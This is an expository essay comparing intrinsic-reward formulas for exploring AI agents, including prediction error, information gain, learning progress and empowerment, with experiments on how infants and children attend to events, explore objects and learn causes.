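What a learner finds out depends on what it tries. A baby that can already move a mobile by kicking might keep kicking, reach for something else or lie still and watch. An agent without a task has a similar choice, often among far more actions. Engineers usually guide that choice with an intrinsic reward, which the agent generates itself. Psychologists have used several of the formulas for this reward to describe what infants attend to.

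### Four signals

In the formulas below, s is the current state, a is an action and s′ is the state that follows. Logarithms are base 2, so results are in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

*Prediction error* is high when something unexpected happens:

prediction error = −log₂ P(s′ | s, a)

P is the probability that the agent's model assigned to what happened. If the model assigned a one-in-eight chance to a toy swinging and the toy swings, the error is 3 bits.

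*Information gain* is the reduction in the agent's uncertainty about how the world works:

information gain = H(G) − H(G | a, o)

G stands for the possible explanations, o is the outcome, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty equal to −Σ p log₂ p. If a baby thinks a ribbon is as likely to move the toy as not, one kick can settle the question and give the baby 1 bit of information, after which a second kick adds none.

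*Learning progress* is the change in how well the agent predicts:

learning progress = | log₂ P_new(s′ | s, a) − log₂ P_old(s′ | s, a) |

If practice raises the probability that the model gives to an event from 1/4 to 1/2, the progress is 1 bit. *WorldLLM* (Levy, Colas and colleagues, 2025) uses this measure for an agent that gathers evidence in a text game while language models write and revise hypotheses about the game's rules. Progress is an absolute value, so getting worse also counts, which can send the agent back to something it is forgetting.

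*Empowerment* is how much the agent's choice of action can determine what happens next:

empowerment = max [ H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s) ]

H(S′ | s) is the uncertainty about the outcome before we know the action, and H(S′ | A, s) is the uncertainty that remains once we know it. "Max" means we use the mix of actions that makes the difference between the two largest.

| Device | Uncertainty before knowing the action | Uncertainty after | Empowerment |
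|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way switch | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| Reliable dial with eight levels | 3 bits | 0 | 3 bits |
| Dial with eight random results | 3 bits | 3 bits | 0 |
| Switch that does the opposite one time in ten | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |

A switch that always does the opposite of its label still gives the agent 1 bit of empowerment, because its effect is reliable. Empowerment covers all the actions available to the agent in a given state, unlike the causal influence score in the mobile simulations, which applied to single actions.

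Prediction error, information gain and learning progress all depend on what the agent knows, whereas empowerment, strictly defined, depends only on the agent's body and surroundings. A baby who has never touched the reliable dial therefore has the same 3 bits of empowerment as an adult who uses it daily.

### How noise traps a curious agent

Suppose an agent can turn either the reliable dial or the random one, and at first gives every level a probability of 1/8. Its first turn of either dial produces a prediction error of 3 bits. With practice it learns what each setting of the reliable dial does, and the error there falls to zero. The random dial still produces 3 bits of error on every turn, because even a perfect model gives each level a probability of 1/8.

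An agent that seeks prediction error will therefore abandon the dial it can master and keep turning the one it can't. Engineers call this the "noisy TV problem", because static on an untuned television would hold the agent's attention in the same way. As Levy and colleagues put it, prediction error doesn't distinguish uncertainty that comes from ignorance, which experience can reduce, from uncertainty that comes from chance.

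| Signal | Reliable dial, before and after learning | Random dial, before and after learning |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 3 bits, then 0 | 3 bits, then still 3 |
| Information gain | Some, then none | Some, then almost none |
| Learning progress | Some, then none | Little, then almost none |
| Empowerment, as the agent estimates it | 0, then 3 bits | 0, then still 0 |

Information gain falls as the agent learns the random dial's probabilities. If the agent starts by treating every possible set of eight probabilities as equally likely, its hundredth turn to the same setting yields only about 0.05 bits.

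Learning progress fades because the new model predicts no better than the old one. But a few lucky predictions can look like progress. Levy and colleagues found that estimates of progress for single events tend to be noisy, so they also tried averaging them over groups of similar events.

An agent seeking empowerment has no reason to turn the random dial, but it may have no reason to turn the reliable one either. If it expects all eight levels to be equally likely at every setting, it will estimate its empowerment at zero for both dials. It has to try the reliable dial for some other reason before it can discover that the dial is controllable.

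Mantiuk and colleagues' grid of ice and lava illustrates both problems. In the simpler version, the agent rewarded only for gaining information kept going onto the ice, where its movements had random results. The agent rewarded only for empowerment stayed in its starting state. An agent rewarded for the sum of the two explored most of the grid and avoided the ice once it had learned that it had no control there. Combining the rewards helped less in the version with DreamerV3.

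The DreamerV3 version also shows how an approximation can bring the trap back. It measured information gain by comparing what the agent inferred after an observation with what it had predicted beforehand. If a patch of ice can produce eight equally likely results and the agent recognises each with certainty, this comparison gives 3 bits every time, even though the agent has learned only which state it is in and nothing more about how ice works.

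Another approximation trains several predictors on different samples of the agent's experience and rewards the agent when their predictions differ. On the random dial, all the predictors eventually settle on the same average, so the differences fade even though each predictor is still usually wrong.

### What holds an infant's attention

In 2012, Celeste Kidd and colleagues showed 7- and 8-month-olds sequences of simple events and used a statistical model to calculate how surprising each event should be, given the ones before it. The infants were most likely to look away when an event was either very predictable or very surprising.

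Infants that sought prediction error would look longest at the most surprising events, so this result is evidence against prediction error as the signal they follow. It fits information gain and learning progress better, since there is often little to learn from obvious or chaotic events. However, the researchers measured how surprising the events were, not how much the infants could learn from them. The infants might also have lost track of the most complicated sequences and given up.

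In 2020, Francesco Poli and colleagues calculated the two quantities separately. They showed 8-month-olds shapes that appeared in different places on a screen, more predictably in some sequences than in others. Infants were more likely to keep watching while new appearances were still changing an ideal learner's expectations.

Events can remain equally surprising while becoming less informative. Suppose a shape can appear in four places, and a learner predicts where by counting past appearances, starting with a count of one for each place. The first appearance has a probability of 1/4, so its surprise is 2 bits, and it shifts the learner's predictions by 0.078 bits. If the first twenty appearances are spread evenly across the four places, the twenty-first is just as surprising as the first but shifts the predictions by only 0.003 bits. An infant that seeks surprise should still be as interested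 as it was at the start, while one that seeks information should be losing interest.

Poli's result therefore supports the idea that infants prefer learning to mere surprise. It doesn't distinguish information gain from learning progress, because a shift in predictions is closely related to both. Neither experiment tests empowerment, since the infants couldn't affect what they saw. Deciding when to stop watching is also much simpler than deciding what to do.

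### Objects that behaved impossibly

In *Observing the unexpected enhances infants' learning and exploration*, Stahl and Feigenson (2015) gave infants a chance to act. They tested 110 infants aged 11 months in four experiments. In one event, a toy car or ball rolled down a ramp and behind a screen, with a wall in its path. The experimenter then removed the screen, and the toy was either resting against the wall or on the far side, as if it had passed through. In another event, the experimenter pushed the toy along a surface, and it either stayed on the surface or went over the edge without falling.

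In the fourth experiment, 40 infants had a minute to play with the toy they had just watched and a new one. Infants who had seen an ordinary event showed no preference, but those who had seen the toy do something impossible preferred it to the new one. Infants who had seen the toy pass through a wall tended to bang it, and those who had seen it float tended to drop it. Each of these groups had only ten infants, though the overall pattern was statistically clear.

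The other experiments tested learning. After seeing a toy do something impossible, infants learned that it squeaked, but they did not learn this if the toy had behaved normally. When ten infants saw an impossible event and the experimenter then demonstrated the squeak with a different toy, they did not learn the sound. If the event had simply excited them, they should have learned more about the second toy too.

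An impossible event produces a high prediction error and leaves a lot to find out, so an infant seeking either prediction error or information would choose the toy that passed through the wall. Perez and Feigenson (2022), in *Violations of expectation trigger infants to search for explanations*, came closer to separating these motives. They first repeated the basic experiment with 46 infants in the same laboratory. Over 30 seconds, infants who had seen the impossible event played with that toy for 3.8 seconds longer than with a new one. The difference was 0.1 seconds for infants who had seen the toy stop at the wall.

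Next, they showed 20 infants the impossible event and then turned the wall round to reveal a large hole. These infants played with the toy for 1.6 seconds less than with the new one. Another 20 infants showed almost no preference, though the difference between this group and the infants who had seen a solid wall was only marginally significant.

The hole explained the original event without making it any less surprising. That favours information gain over prediction error, unless the hole merely distracted the infants. Perez and Feigenson doubt that it did, partly because infants who looked longer at the hole played more with the new toy, whereas those who looked longer at a solid wall did not. But infants who found the hole most distracting might also have looked at it longest. A wall with a hole too small for the toy would be a better comparison, because it would look just as odd without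 explaining the event.

An experiment by Sim and Xu (2017), described by Perez and Feigenson, provides independent support. An experimenter drew balls from two boxes, each containing many colours, while 13-month-olds watched. She drew a mixture from one box and, very improbably, only one colour from the other. The infants later spent more time touching and reaching into the second box. This extends the finding about exploration to a different kind of surprise, but it doesn't test whether infants choose an action that suits the question.

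Stahl and Feigenson interpret the banging and dropping as tests of hypotheses, but Perez and Feigenson point out that infants might instead be trying to reproduce what they saw. A baby who wanted to see the car float again would have to let go of it. Trying to reproduce the event would be closer to Piaget's secondary circular reactions, in which babies try to bring back an interesting result.

*Telling Apart Motor Noise and Exploratory Behavior, in Early Development* offers a simpler account of how infants handle objects. An unexpected change may make them try a wider variety of actions, and they may then keep the informative ones. More variety alone wouldn't explain why one group banged the toy and the other dropped it, especially since the toy behaved normally once they had it. The account is harder to rule out for infants who have had longer to discover which actions are useful.

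Researchers also disagree about what counts as surprise. *Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain* notes that possible and impossible outcomes must look different, and that some psychologists think this difference explains why infants look longer at impossible ones. Stahl and Kibbe (2022) reply that follow-up experiments have ruled out visual novelty and excitement as explanations for the extra learning and exploration. But *No clear evidence for a domain-general violation of expectation effect* found no clear pupil response in 21 infants aged 9 to 10 months across four kinds of event. Adults' pupils usually widen with surprise, but a study this small could easily miss an effect in infants.

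### Does gaining control mean learning causes?

The psychologist Alison Gopnik thinks a desire for control may help explain how children learn causes. Yiu and colleagues, including Gopnik, argue that an agent with an accurate causal model will necessarily become more empowered, and that gaining empowerment will make its model more accurate.

The argument starts from the interventionist definition of a cause, under which one thing causes another if intervening to change the first changes the second. Empowerment is high when different actions reliably lead to different outcomes. If the actions qualify as interventions, the relations that give an agent control are causal. A child that looks for things it can control should therefore find causes, and knowing those causes should help it control more.

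Seeking control could also make learning easier. Scientists often represent causal hypotheses as diagrams, with arrows from causes to effects and no loops. There are 25 possible diagrams for three variables, 29,281 for five and about 4 × 10^18 for ten. A child can't check them all, but it can notice which events change when it does something different. Yiu and colleagues suggest that children might learn individual causal links this way and combine them later.

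In experiments from the 1970s, babies turned their heads to switch on lights. They kept doing this after they had stopped watching the lights, apart from a brief glance, which is hard to explain if seeing the lights was the reward. The babies may have enjoyed having an effect, as Carolyn Rovee-Collier suspected of the babies in her mobile experiments. A model-free learner could also keep turning its head for a while out of habit, but the glance is more interesting because it suggests that the babies were checking that the lights had come on.

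"Necessarily" is too strong for both halves of the argument. An agent can have control without a causal model. For example, a model-free agent can learn the right dial setting for every brightness it needs without storing anything about the lamp. An agent can even have control with a false causal model, like the one that operates a door with a lever but models the light as the cause of its reward.

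An agent can also have a true model of something it can't control. Knowing that the moon causes the tides doesn't let anyone move the moon. Someone who discovers that a dial is random has learned something true about it, but still has 0 bits of control.

Control can also increase without learning. Tying a ribbon to a baby's ankle raises the baby's empowerment before the baby has moved. Yiu and colleagues accept this and compare it to engineering, which changes the world to suit the agent, while science revises the agent's model of the world. A reward for empowerment would therefore encourage an agent both to change its world and to learn about it.

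Finally, an agent can overestimate its control if something else prompts its actions. In the draughty room with no ribbon, the agent's true empowerment is zero, but it would get about 0.17 bits if it calculated this from how often its leg and the toy moved together.

The argument for seeking control is strongest when the agent can manipulate the cause and nothing that prompts its actions also affects the outcome. Seeking control then produces the kind of evidence a causal model requires. But it gives the agent little reason to study causes it can't influence, such as the weather.

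Dai and Gopnik, in *Understand Intrinsic Motivation in Causal Learning Through Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2025), tested the connection in two experiments with about 40 adults each. In the first, people combined coloured objects in a virtual pot for up to ten minutes to discover a hidden rule, then answered 12 questions about new combinations. They tended to choose combinations that scored higher on empowerment, information gain and variety, but only empowerment predicted how well they answered. People who scored one standard deviation higher on empowerment had 41 per cent higher odds of a correct answer.

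In the second experiment, people built objects and tested which features made a detector light up. Both empowerment and information gain predicted how many features they identified correctly.

The experiments may have produced different results because they calculated information gain differently. The first based it on how rarely a person had tried a combination, which is a measure of novelty, while the second calculated the reduction in uncertainty about the rule. The results also don't show whether choosing combinations that gave people control helped them learn the rule, because people who had already worked out part of it would have found those combinations easier to choose.

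### Three star machines

Yiu and colleagues tested children's preferences more directly with 80 children aged 5 to 10 and 120 adults. These were not infants, and the children could understand spoken instructions. They watched a narrator drop stars into three machines, each with a large, a medium and a small slot:

- The *controllable* machine made stars of one size, whichever slot the narrator used.
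- The *controllable and variable* machine made large stars from the large slot, medium stars from the medium slot and small stars from the small slot.
- The *variable* machine made stars of random sizes.

If the action is the choice of slot and the outcome is the star's size, the controllable and variable machine offers log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of empowerment. The other two are the random machine and the one Yiu and colleagues call controllable, which is reliable but gives the same result whichever slot is chosen. Both offer 0 bits, so empowerment can't explain a preference between them.

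The researchers then added an extra-small slot to each machine and asked for an extra-small star. About 46 per cent of the children and 81 per cent of the adults chose the correct slot, compared with 33 per cent expected by chance. Participants also did better than chance when making hats of different sizes and light bulbs of different brightness, so they could apply what they had learned about the machines to new objects. But because the researchers specified what to make, these tasks don't show that anyone wanted control for its own sake.

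When asked at the end which machine they would keep to "work to make new things", 49 per cent of the children and 75 per cent of the adults chose the one that was both controllable and variable. When asked which they would keep to play with, 59 per cent of the adults still chose it, but only 31 per cent of the children did, and the children's choices were spread almost evenly across the three machines.

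We would most expect an intrinsic reward to guide children during play, so this result doesn't support the idea that they mainly seek empowerment. Both children and adults chose the random machine more often when the question was about play. Some may have wanted surprises, although children who answered at random would also have spread their choices evenly.

In a second study, 66 children and 60 adults chose the slots themselves. Each of two machines controlled one feature of the stars, either size or brightness, while the other feature varied at random. More than 70 per cent of the children chose the size machine when the goal was to make the stars bigger, and the brightness machine when the goal was to make them brighter. These children could therefore ignore random variation that didn't matter for the task.

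To test whether infants seek empowerment, researchers would need toys that are equally easy to predict but offer different amounts of control. One toy could play a different note depending on where the baby touched it, while another played the same notes in a fixed order whatever the baby did. Once infants had learned both patterns, neither toy would offer more information or learning progress. An infant who sought empowerment should still prefer the toy that responded to touch.

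### Children, adults and agents in the same game

*Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2025) compared people and agents in Crafter, a game like Minecraft. The researchers recruited 51 children at a museum and analysed data from 26, all at least eight years old, because younger children found the game too difficult. The children and 24 adults played for up to 20 minutes without a stated goal or a visible score.

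The researchers also trained three kinds of agent for a million steps. The first earned rewards for reaching the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar situations, which approximates information gain. The second earned rewards for visiting varied states, and the third for staying alive and unlocking achievements, such as making a pickaxe.

To measure the variety of a player's experience, the researchers used the entropy of the states visited:

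state entropy = −Σ p(s) log p(s)

Here p(s) is the share of the player's time spent in state s. A player who divides the time equally between four states scores 2 bits, and one who stays in one state the whole time scores 0.

Adults unlocked more achievements than both the children and the agents with intrinsic rewards. Among both children and adults, players with higher entropy and empowerment made more progress, but those with higher information gain did not. Entropy rose quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment rose steadily. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that agents might do best to seek variety first and control later.

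The measures themselves may explain some of these results. As in Dai and Gopnik's first experiment, information gain was a count of novelty, so pressing every button everywhere would raise it even if most of the buttons did nothing. The researchers calculated each player's empowerment from the effects that player had produced, and added it up over all the states visited. Unlocking achievements also requires producing new effects, so empowerment and achievements were likely to rise together whatever the player wanted.

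The agents' results show that we can't tell what a learner is seeking just from what it ends up with. The agent rewarded for achievements gained more empowerment than the children, although it wasn't rewarded for that. The agent rewarded for varied states ended up with less variety than the other trained agents.

The agents needed more than 100 times as many steps as people to reach similar levels, but this comparison is also unequal because 77 per cent of the children and 54 per cent of the adults had played Minecraft before.

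The children's remarks suggest that they chose what to do by setting themselves a goal and then working towards it. Robots that learn by goal babbling do something similar, whereas an agent that pursues one of the four signals scores each outcome by a fixed formula. Among the ten children who talked to themselves enough for the analysis, those who more often expressed goals, such as "I need meat!", unlocked more achievements. The correlation was 0.8, though ten children are too few to be confident about its size.

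### Twenty-four rewards compared

In November 2026, Keller and colleagues published a much broader comparison of intrinsic rewards. They gave 24 intrinsic rewards to agents based on DreamerV3 and let the agents explore without task rewards. They then tested how well new policies could learn tasks using the agents' world models. Each intrinsic reward affected the world model only through the experience it led the agent to collect, so the test measured how useful that experience was.

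| Family | What the agent seeks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Curiosity | Surprise, uncertainty or learning progress | Disagreement among five predictors |
| Entropy | States unlike those it has visited before | Distance from the most similar remembered states |
| Competency | Different outcomes that it can reliably produce | Empowerment, or a set of distinct skills |

The curiosity rewards did best overall, but no single reward was best in every setting. In 25 tasks where agents controlled simulated bodies and received direct information about the joints, several rewards produced policies that did as well as agents trained on the tasks themselves. In a version of Crafter where agents received images, the best policy reached only 51 per cent of the performance of agents trained on the task.

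The most successful reward in the Crafter tests combined two kinds of novelty, a method called Never Give Up:

reward = novelty within this episode × novelty over the agent's lifetime

The agent earns little reward for returning to a place it has just visited, even if that was its first visit, and less and less for a place it visits in every episode. After 500,000 steps practicing the game's tasks, an agent that had first explored with this reward scored 15.8, compared with 5.9 for one that started from scratch. The second agent needed about 3.1 million steps to catch up.

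Simple prediction error also did well, despite the noise trap. It produced an average gain of 17.7 per cent across nine settings, compared with 12.8 per cent for a more elaborate version that learned its own features to predict. Perhaps most of what the agents encountered was learnable, so they had few chances to get stuck on noise. A comparison that included something like the random dial might rank the rewards differently.

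The competency rewards, which include empowerment, did poorly when the agents had to learn from images. Keller and colleagues suspect the problem was estimating empowerment, not the goal itself. An agent can count how often each setting leads to each level when a dial has eight labelled levels, but with images it must also learn which of thousands of changing pixels its actions affect. The result is therefore only weak evidence against the idea that control is worth seeking.

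Curiosity may sometimes save time without changing what an agent can eventually learn. In *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration*, Tinker, Doya and Tani (2025) trained simulated robots to obey commands such as "push red cube". The robots practised 60 of 180 possible commands and then attempted the others. After 60,000 rounds of training, robots that also earned rewards for curiosity succeeded at 85 per cent of the new commands, compared with 41 per cent for robots without those rewards. After twice as much training, the robots without curiosity rewards reached 81 per cent.

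## From one's own effects to causes in the wider world

A baby who kicks to move a toy may know only what its own leg can do. An older child knows that a brother's hand or a rolling ball would move the toy too. Psychologists disagree about whether this later understanding, that other people and objects can also make things move, develops from the baby's understanding of its own actions.

James Woodward, a philosopher who helped develop the interventionist definition of a cause, distinguishes three kinds of causal learning. *Causal Cognition, Force Dynamics and Early Hunting Technologies* explains that in "egocentric" learning, an individual learns what its own actions cause, and ordinary conditioning is enough. In "agent causal learning", it also learns from what others do. A young chimpanzee that watches her mother crack a nut with a stone may grasp that she could do the same. *Events and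 Causal Mappings Modeled in Conceptual Spaces* describes a third kind, which combines the first two with patterns in nature. For example, someone who has seen the wind shake fruit from a tree might shake a branch.

### Toys that stick to mittens

Three-month-olds can't yet pick things up, so psychologists can give them this ability and see what else changes. In 2002, Amy Needham and colleagues gave babies mittens covered in the soft side of Velcro and toys covered in the hooked side, so a clumsy swipe was enough to pick up a toy.

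Sommerville, Amanda Woodward and Needham (2005) used these "sticky mittens" to test whether acting changes how babies see other people's actions. Each baby watched a hand reach repeatedly for one of two toys, such as a bear rather than a ball, until the baby lost interest. The researchers then swapped the toys' positions. If the baby had understood the reaches as aimed at the bear, it should look longer when the hand went to the old place and took the ball than when it went to the new place and took the bear. Only babies who had already played with the mittens showed this difference.

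The trained babies had also watched their own hands move the toys, and watching alone might have been enough. To separate acting from watching, Gerson and Woodward tested 60 infants aged three and a half months (*Learning from their own actions*, 2014). Half of them wore the mittens for three minutes. Each of the others was paired with one of these infants and watched an experimenter's mittened hand move the same toys for at least as long as that infant had. The infants who acted moved a toy while looking at it for 50 seconds on average, and the others watched for 66 seconds. In the test, the infants who had acted looked about 5.5 seconds longer when the hand took the new toy, while those who had watched showed no reliable preference.

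The two kinds of experience still differed in other ways. The infants' own mittens typically touched the toys six or seven times, compared with three for the experimenter's mitten. The infants who watched saw all the movement in one block, while for those who acted it was spread over three minutes. Gerson and Woodward found no sign that the number of touches mattered, but they could not rule out an effect of the spacing.

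What the infants learned may have been narrow. When Gerson and Woodward trained 30 more infants with a block and a smiley face, then tested them with the bear and ball, the infants showed no preference. This group did not differ significantly from the infants who had trained with the bear and ball, so the experiment can't establish that the learning failed to transfer. Other evidence does suggest that it was narrow. Reviewing earlier experiments, Liu, Brooks and Spelke (2019) note in *Origins of the concepts cause, cost, and goal in prereaching infants* that trained babies see a person's reach as aimed at a toy only if the person wears the same mittens and touches the same toys as in training. Babies who had learned that people act for a purpose should also see the goal when the mittens or toys are different.

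An experiment by David Rakison and Lauren Krogh came closest to testing whether infants can go from learning that their own hands move objects to learning that one object moves another. *The sticky mittens paradigm* (van den Berg and Gredebäck, 2020) describes how infants aged four and a half months played with either sticky or ordinary toys and then watched a red ball run into a green one. Only the infants who had used the sticky toys responded when the causal event was reversed. Moving things by touch may therefore help a baby see one object as moving another. But again, the infants did not extend this to new situations.

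### Doubts about the mittens

Van den Berg and Gredebäck reviewed 17 studies that followed Needham's and found only weak support for her original claim that the mittens help babies learn to reach and grasp. In one influential experiment, infants who trained with mittens went from reaching and grasping 12 to 30 per cent of the time, while infants who watched a parent move the toys went from 5 to 12 per cent. But the mittens group was already reaching more than twice as much before the training, and several later papers reused the same infants' data.

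*A Pre‐registered sticky mittens study* (van den Berg, Libertus and colleagues, 2022), a larger experiment, found no detectable benefit from the mittens. The researchers published their plans in advance and randomly assigned 96 Swedish three-month-olds to two weeks of mittens, two weeks of watching or no training. Across all three groups, the share of time spent reaching and grasping rose from 4.0 to 9.7 per cent.

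This result does not contradict Gerson and Woodward's, because it concerns the infants' own reaching, not how they see other people's. According to the 2020 review, the evidence on how infants see other people's actions is much stronger, with six independent studies in its favour. However, the infants in one of those six, by Liu and colleagues, received no training.

Liu and Almeida, in *Knowing before doing*, combined data from nearly 400 infants aged two to four months who had taken versions of the test with two toys. In one analysis, training increased the infants' preference for looking at the new goal by about 1.0 second (plausible range −1.0 to 3.1). Seeing clear evidence of the person's goal increased it by 3.4 seconds (0.6 to 6.5). The ranges overlap, but infants of this age may learn more about a reach from what they see than from what they have done.

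### Understanding a reach without being able to reach

Liu and colleagues showed videos to 152 three-month-olds who had never worn the mittens. A person reached over a barrier for a ball. Then the barrier disappeared, and the person reached either straight for the ball or along the old curved path. An infant who understood why the hand had gone over the barrier should find the curved reach odd and look at it longer.

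In some videos, the person lifted the ball. In others, the ball lit up and made a sound when the person touched it. In a third version, the hand stopped two centimetres short of the ball, and the ball lit up half a second later.

| What the infants saw first | Infants | Looking at the detour | Looking at the direct reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gloved hand lifts ball | 20 | 18.0 s | 16.8 s |
| Bare hand lifts ball | 20 | 9.7 s | 8.0 s |
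| Touch lights ball | 20 | 15.4 s | 12.4 s |
| Touch lights ball, barrier not in the way | 20 | 8.8 s | 10.1 s |
| Ball lights without touch | 20 | 15.3 s | 16.4 s |
| Touch lights ball (repeat) | 26 | 12.2 s | 7.8 s |
| Ball lights without touch (repeat) | 26 | 11.4 s | 12.9 s |

Infants looked longer at the detour when a touch had lit the ball, but not when the ball lit up without a touch. They also did not look longer when the barrier had never been in the way, so they did not simply prefer curved movements. Liu and colleagues conclude that three-month-olds already see people as agents who change things by touching them. The repeat experiment makes the basic result more convincing, because the researchers planned it in advance and did not know which videos each infant was watching.

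The interpretation is less certain. The researchers acknowledge that infants might look longer at the detour because something had vanished from a familiar path, not because they thought it inefficient. They also introduced the gap and the delay together, so we can't tell which one mattered. Three-month-olds have also caused many things without reaching, since by that age they can learn to move a mobile by kicking. The experiments therefore count against the idea that infants must reach before they can understand a reach, but don't show that infants could understand one without any experience of having an effect.

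Woo, Liu and Spelke (2023), in *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches*, found that three-month-olds can also learn a person's goal by watching. When the person always reached for the same toy in the same place, infants looked for 22 seconds at both kinds of test reach, which was reasonable because she could have wanted either the toy or the place. Infants expected her to want the toy if they had seen her follow it to different places, and the place if they had seen her reach there whatever it held.

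Woo and colleagues suggest that the mittens may teach infants that a hand's touch causes an object to move. Ni Choisdealbha and Meltzoff (2026) likewise warn that the training may work through the information it provides and not through movement itself. But the infants who watched in Gerson and Woodward's study also saw a mitten touch toys and move them, for longer than the other infants did. If only information mattered, the watching infants should have learned too, unless three touches were too few.

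All these experiments depend on how long infants look, which can vary for several reasons. In *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour*, Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2024) analysed 76 studies of 1,899 infants and concluded that infants look longer both at events that appear new and at events that are new in meaning. Measuring where infants look before a hand arrives does not avoid all the problems. Several laboratories tried to repeat a finding that 11-month-olds expect a hand to keep reaching for the same toy, and reported in *Infants' perception of goal-directed actions* (2019) that infants instead expected the hand to follow its old path.

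### One ball hits another

Some evidence suggests that infants recognise causes in events that involve no person. Albert Michotte, a psychologist who held that people perceive causation directly, showed adults a shape that moved until it touched another, which then moved off. The adults saw the first shape launch the second. When he left a gap between the shapes or a pause before the second one moved, the impression faded.

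In 1987, Alan Leslie and Stephanie Keeble tested whether six-month-olds have this impression. They showed some infants a film of one block launching another, and other infants a film in which the second block moved only after a pause. Once the infants had lost interest, the researchers played each group's film backwards. Both reversals changed the direction of movement and the order in which the blocks moved, but only the reversal of the launching film also swapped cause and effect. Infants who had watched the launching film regained more interest than the others.

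Liu and colleagues cite a study in which even newborns preferred to look at launching, and another in which newly hatched chicks preferred objects that had taken part in causal events. They think infants under six months detect contact and timing, but that no evidence yet, including the newborns' preference, shows that they interpret a collision as one object causing another to move. Research is also scarce. Liu and Almeida found only two suitable papers on infants aged two to four months and excluded both from their analysis.

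Supporters of the "core knowledge" position, including Elizabeth Spelke and Susan Carey, hold that babies are born with a few specialised systems for reasoning about things like objects and people. Baillargeon, Scott and Bian (2016) describe a system for reasoning about agents as a "skeletal explanatory framework", which includes the expectation that agents will not waste effort. On this view, acting helps infants fill in details but doesn't give them their first idea of a cause.

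The evidence from three-month-olds fits this position but doesn't prove it. As Liu and colleagues acknowledge, infants could have learned that hands change things by watching people for three months, and nobody has shown that newborns think people can cause anything.

Seeing a launch is also far from having a causal model. The adults in Michotte's experiments saw a cause even though neither shape moved the other. An infant with the same impression might not know that stopping the first ball would keep the second from moving. To find out, researchers would have to let the infant stop a ball, or test whether the infant expects the second ball to stay still after someone else stops the first.

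### What helpless infants can learn by watching

Rhodri Cusack, Marc'Aurelio Ranzato and Christine Charvet proposed in *Helpless infants are learning a foundation model* (2024) that human infants' long period of helplessness is useful because of what they learn during it. A foundation model is a large neural network that learns general patterns from a great deal of data before people adapt it to particular tasks. They suggest that infants similarly learn about the world through their senses, then use what they have learned once they can act.

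The proposal would explain how infants can know something about reaching before they reach. It is more plausible because the Minecraft agent learned mostly from video and needed recorded actions for only a small part of it. But infants still have to tell causes from coincidences, and watching more of the same events does not always help them do so.

Watching people can help infants learn about causes, because people intervene in the world. When a mother presses a switch and a lamp comes on, whatever made her press it usually didn't also light the lamp in some other way, so the baby sees something close to an experiment without having to act.

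### Whose action came first?

If infants treat other people's actions as experiments, they should learn causes more readily from those actions than from the same events without a person. Andrew Meltzoff, Anna Waismeyer and Alison Gopnik tested this in *Learning About Causes From People* (2012) with children aged two to four. The children saw two identical objects. Activating one set off an effect some distance away, while activating the other did nothing. When a person activated the objects, children usually chose the effective one for themselves and looked towards where the effect would happen.

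The youngest children, aged 24 to 36 months, were less likely to work out the cause when the same pattern occurred without human intervention. *The case of CAUSE* treats this as evidence that human action has a special role in causal learning.

Just copying the adult would not have told the children which of the two objects to choose, because the adult had acted on both. The order of events also mattered. When the effect came before the action, children chose at random, although the same object was still paired with the effect. If they had learned only a simple association between the two, they would still have chosen that object.

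Toddlers have a similar difficulty when one object appears to act on another. Elizabeth Bonawitz and colleagues reported in 2010 that two-year-olds who saw a block slide into a base learned to expect that a toy connected to the base would then light up and spin. But unlike four-year-olds, they did not push the block to make this happen.

In *Mind the Gap*, Muentener, Bonawitz and colleagues (2012) examined whether toddlers merely found it hard to start the action themselves. They hid the point where the block would meet the base and measured where toddlers looked, so the children didn't have to act. Toddlers took account of whether the block had touched the base only if an agent might have set it moving, or if the experimenter used causal language such as "the block can make it go". The difficulty therefore seems to lie partly in how toddlers understood the event. It also seems that either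 a person's action or a few words can help.

A person may also help for reasons other than toddlers' understanding of intervention. Toddlers pay attention to people, and a hand shows them how to operate an object as well as what it does. To test whether these reasons explain the benefit, experimenters could have a person touch the object without moving it, just before it moved by itself. Toddlers would see as much of the person, but nobody would have caused the movement.

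### An order that experiments could refute

Goddu and Gopnik put these findings into a developmental order. Children first learn what follows from their own actions, then learn from other people's actions, and finally come to understand causes that involve no agent. As their knowledge becomes less tied to their own actions, they can use it more widely. After seeing wind blow out a candle, a child can work out how to blow one out herself, but a learner that knew only the effects of its own past actions could not.

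The evidence from toddlers fits the later part of this order well. The looking experiments fit less well, because infants distinguish launching from similar events by six months, long before they can use one object's effect on another. Goddu and Gopnik could reply that noticing a difference is not the same as knowing how to intervene. That is reasonable, but if only action counts as evidence of causal understanding, infants will always seem to understand their own effects first, because experiments on the other two stages require more skill from them.

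A fairer test would measure the same response in every condition. For example, infants could learn which of two buttons makes a toy light up by pressing both themselves, by watching somebody else press them, or by watching the buttons go down on their own. They would then choose a button. If infants first succeeded at the same age in all three conditions, that would count against the order. It would be refuted if they succeeded with the self-moving buttons first.

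The proposal could also make the stronger claim that each stage *depends* on the one before, not just that the stages appear in order. If so, giving infants more control should help them understand the effects of other people's actions, and limiting their movement should delay that understanding. Researchers have tested the first prediction with the mittens, with mixed results. They could test the second with the Tajik infants who spend most of the day bound in a cradle. If these infants understood other people's effects as early as infants who move freely, that would suggest that hours of free movement aren't essential. It wouldn't show that practice is unnecessary, because these infants do get some.

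### Preschoolers take causes apart

By age four, children can work out what causes what from other people's interventions in simple cases, according to *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026). They also notice when the evidence is inadequate. In 2007, Laura Schulz and Elizabeth Bonawitz showed preschoolers a box with two levers and two puppets that popped up. Some children and the experimenter always pressed both levers at once, so the children couldn't tell which lever raised which puppet. These children kept playing with the box even though a new one was available. Children who had seen the levers work separately preferred the new box.

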